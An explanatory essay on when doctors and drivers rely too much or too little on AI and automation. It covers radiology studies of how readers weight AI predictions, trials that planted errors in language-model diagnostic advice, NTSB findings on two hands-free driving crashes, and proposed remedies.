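
Over-reliance means following a machine, or failing to check it, when the person's own judgement was more likely to be right. Under-reliance means overruling the machine when it was more likely to be right. A single mistake is not enough to establish either, because a doctor who sensibly follows a program that is right 90% of the time will still be wrong 10% of the time.

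Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a program in 90%, with two possible answers per case and independent errors. They disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the program is right in 18 of these and the doctor in 8. If the doctor accepts the program's answer in a random half of the disagreements, she gets 85% of all cases right. She is relying on the program too little, because she would get 90% right by always following it. If their accuracies were swapped, the same habit would again give 85%, but she would be relying on the program too much, because she would get 90% right without it.

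To beat the program in the first example, the doctor has to overrule more wrong answers than correct ones. If she catches four of its eight errors in these disagreements, she can reject at most three of its 18 correct answers. Knowing the program's average accuracy isn't enough for this, because she also needs some idea of which answers to doubt.

### How radiologists weigh a program's predictions

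Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well professionals judge a machine's skill. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. Some readings came with an AI program's probability for each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The program was given only the X-ray. Because most of these diseases have no definitive test, the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

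Most of the radiologists read each patient once. Another 33 read every patient under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. A further 35 read 50 patients without AI and then read them again with it. These repeated readings let the researchers compare how the same person judged the same X-ray with and without AI.

The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates 18% closer to the program's, but on average they became no more accurate. They also took about 4% longer. The clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the experts' answer, so the radiologists had useful information that the program lacked.

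The average conceals gains and losses that cancelled out. The program helped when it was confident that a disease was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Extra information should never make a perfectly rational reader worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly. Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined it with this formula:

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = b \times \text{evidence from the AI} + d \times \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

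Here $p$ is the radiologist's probability of disease before seeing the prediction and $p'$ is her probability afterwards. The evidence is the logarithm of how many times more common such a prediction is among diseased patients than among healthy ones. A rational radiologist would set both weights to 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what she already knows. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading.

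Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction is nine times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. If that evidence is all new to her, she should raise her estimate to 69%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. On its own it can't do harm, because her estimate still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

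The harm comes from a second mistake, treating the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading when both come from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease, and a radiologist raises her estimate to 50% because of a shadow. The AI's prediction is 30%. Because that is above 10%, she takes it as further evidence of disease and, with the estimated weights, goes up to 59%. But she has already counted the shadow, and a lower estimate from the same image should usually make her less suspicious. The real radiologists also raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although combining the two correctly would have lowered them.

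So urging radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. If the radiologist in the last example gave the AI full weight but still ignored the overlap, her estimate would jump to 79%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. They worked out the best split from the AI's prediction, a cost of $10 per human reading and a range of costs for a missed diagnosis. For one common finding, airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance.

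This is good evidence against assuming that a person plus a program must do better than either alone, but the evidence for the recommended split is weaker. The study used expert opinions as the correct answers, and these may contain errors that other radiologists share. Like the CoDoC results, the split also assumes that radiologists would read the cases left to them as they read a normal mix. The program is an academic one from 2019, and a much more accurate one would shift more cases to the AI. Assistance would become more attractive if radiologists learned to use the program better.

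The radiologists also differed a lot, and 48% of them did improve with AI. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicts who gains. They cite a more promising predictor from *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, which found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more. This makes sense, because knowing when to defer to the AI requires estimating both its accuracy and one's own, but it is still a correlation in one data set.

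*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) points the same way. This trial compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the unassisted group. Some of that gap may come from doctors not knowing how to prompt the model, rather than from distrusting its answers.

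Doctors in these experiments had little time to learn what the program was good at. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all.

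The rejection rate may have fallen because the radiologists learned that the software was usually right, or because they stopped checking. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the period, which would make the second explanation plausible, but their reading speed and patient deaths did not change. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to know whether radiologists still rejected incorrect flags.

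### When the advice is wrong

Experimenters can measure this directly by planting errors in the machine's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

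Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors in half of the recommendations scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The drop in score on the cases with errors was probably about twice as large, since the other half had none. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

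All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from wrong advice. Because the trial also had no group without AI, it shows only that the doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, not that they would have done better alone.

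*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI advice than without AI help.

Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

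| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have had little reason to prefer the experienced readers. When the suggestion was wrong, even the experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The setting was artificial, with wrong suggestions appearing soon after an initial run of correct ones.

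Doctors give AI too little weight in some experiments and follow its mistakes in others. Both would happen if doctors moved partway towards almost any advice, because they would then gain too little from good advice and lose too much from bad advice, like the doctor who defers to the AI in a random half of disagreements.

### Attention behind the wheel

A doctor considers advice case by case, but a driver using a Level 2 system has to keep watching for hazards while the car steers and almost never needs help. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car at more than 70 mph, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid it.

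In San Antonio, the stopped car was visible for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. Another driver had swerved around it moments earlier. The Ford's driver was looking at the central screen for directions to a charging station. The Ford had warned him to watch the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the road for about one second in total, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds.

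The driver had covered more than 11,000 miles in the car and knew how the system worked. The NTSB concluded that he was distracted and relied too much on the automation, by which it means using an automated system without monitoring it properly or in situations it wasn't designed for.

Long periods of good performance encourage drivers to look away from the road, because each glance away that ends well seems to confirm that looking away is safe. A driver's own record is far too short to justify that belief. Even 11,000 miles without an incident would be compatible with a system that, without driver intervention, crashed once every 3,700 miles, about 90 times as often as human drivers who crash three times per million miles.

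Rare hazards are also harder to see. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which only 1% of road scenes contained a hazard. People given a brief look at each scene missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. In a simulator study of ordinary driving, people who had looked at an in-car display for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and never crashed. A driver who expects no hazard and looks away for longer, as drivers do when a car helps with steering, is more likely to miss a hazard and slower to respond to one.

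The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about trust. The driver was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the legal limit. She was probably also using a phone. NTSB attributed the distraction to overreliance on and misuse of the automation, but it never interviewed her, and drunk drivers also use phones in cars without automation.

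Neither crash shows how often this happens. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes, three of them fatal, with its Level 2 systems in use. The NTSB considers the federal data on such crashes incomplete. Without the miles driven, a crash count also can't show whether the systems make drivers less safe overall.

### Remedies

Telling doctors how far to trust each AI answer changed their decisions in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

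The ratings came from three other language models, so the light could stay green when all three made the same error. The trial also can't show which part of the display helped. A probability alone may not help much, since the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw one with every prediction and still did worse when the prediction was uncertain. Perhaps a red light helps because it prompts the doctor to look again, whereas a probability of 40% leaves her to work out what to do.

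The evidence on explanations is mixed. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases, with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats or with no advice (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*).

| Format of the advice | Gain in accuracy over no advice | Model's first answer correct | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis |
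|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 5.0 points (not significant) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 2.5 points (not significant) | 65% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Radiologists clearly made the best decisions when the model gave step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped them catch the model's errors, but the last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. Some of the gain may come from better advice, since the model was right more often in that format. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct, but not when they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. When the advice was wrong, radiologists did worst with the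 list, perhaps because five plausible options look like a thorough search.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that seeing a model's reasoning didn't protect doctors from its misleading answers. The doctors first answered alone, then saw the model's answer, and then its reasoning. When the model's answer was misleading, their own often stayed the same or got worse. Yet they tended to rate the misleading answers as neutral or negative, so a hospital that measured trust with a questionnaire might have concluded that they were suitably sceptical.

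Stated trust was also a poor guide to how much radiologists relied on the AI in the radiology experiment. Only 16% of those surveyed thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to be helpful in practice, yet as a group they gave it about a quarter of the weight they should have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations sometimes increase users' trust in incorrect recommendations.

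A program can still mislead doctors who give their own judgement first, even though committing to an answer should help them notice when the program's answer differs. This happened to some doctors in the blood disease study. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 radiologists read every X-ray before seeing the AI's prediction, and found no sign that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality. Neither study was designed to test the order as a remedy, so it might work better if doctors also had to explain each change of mind.

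Training has mostly been general. Agarwal and colleagues gave their radiologists figures on the program's performance and 50 examples of its output, told them that it used only the X-ray, and tested their understanding. The radiologists still counted the same shadow twice. More specific training might prevent this, for instance by having doctors predict when the program will fail and then showing them the right answer. The trials of wrong advice didn't test this, because they gave doctors a general course instead.

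For drivers, the main proposals are meant to limit the consequences of misplaced trust rather than correct it. NTSB has called for driver monitoring that detects distraction better and for changes to BlueCruise that reduce speeding. Ford's system restarted its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced at the road, so the San Antonio driver could keep looking back at the screen. Adding up glances away from the road over a longer period would probably have detected his distraction, but not the Philadelphia driver's. The system recorded her as looking ahead for the whole of the last five seconds before the crash, although a camera image from two seconds before it shows her holding what looks like a phone. The system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the same line of sight.
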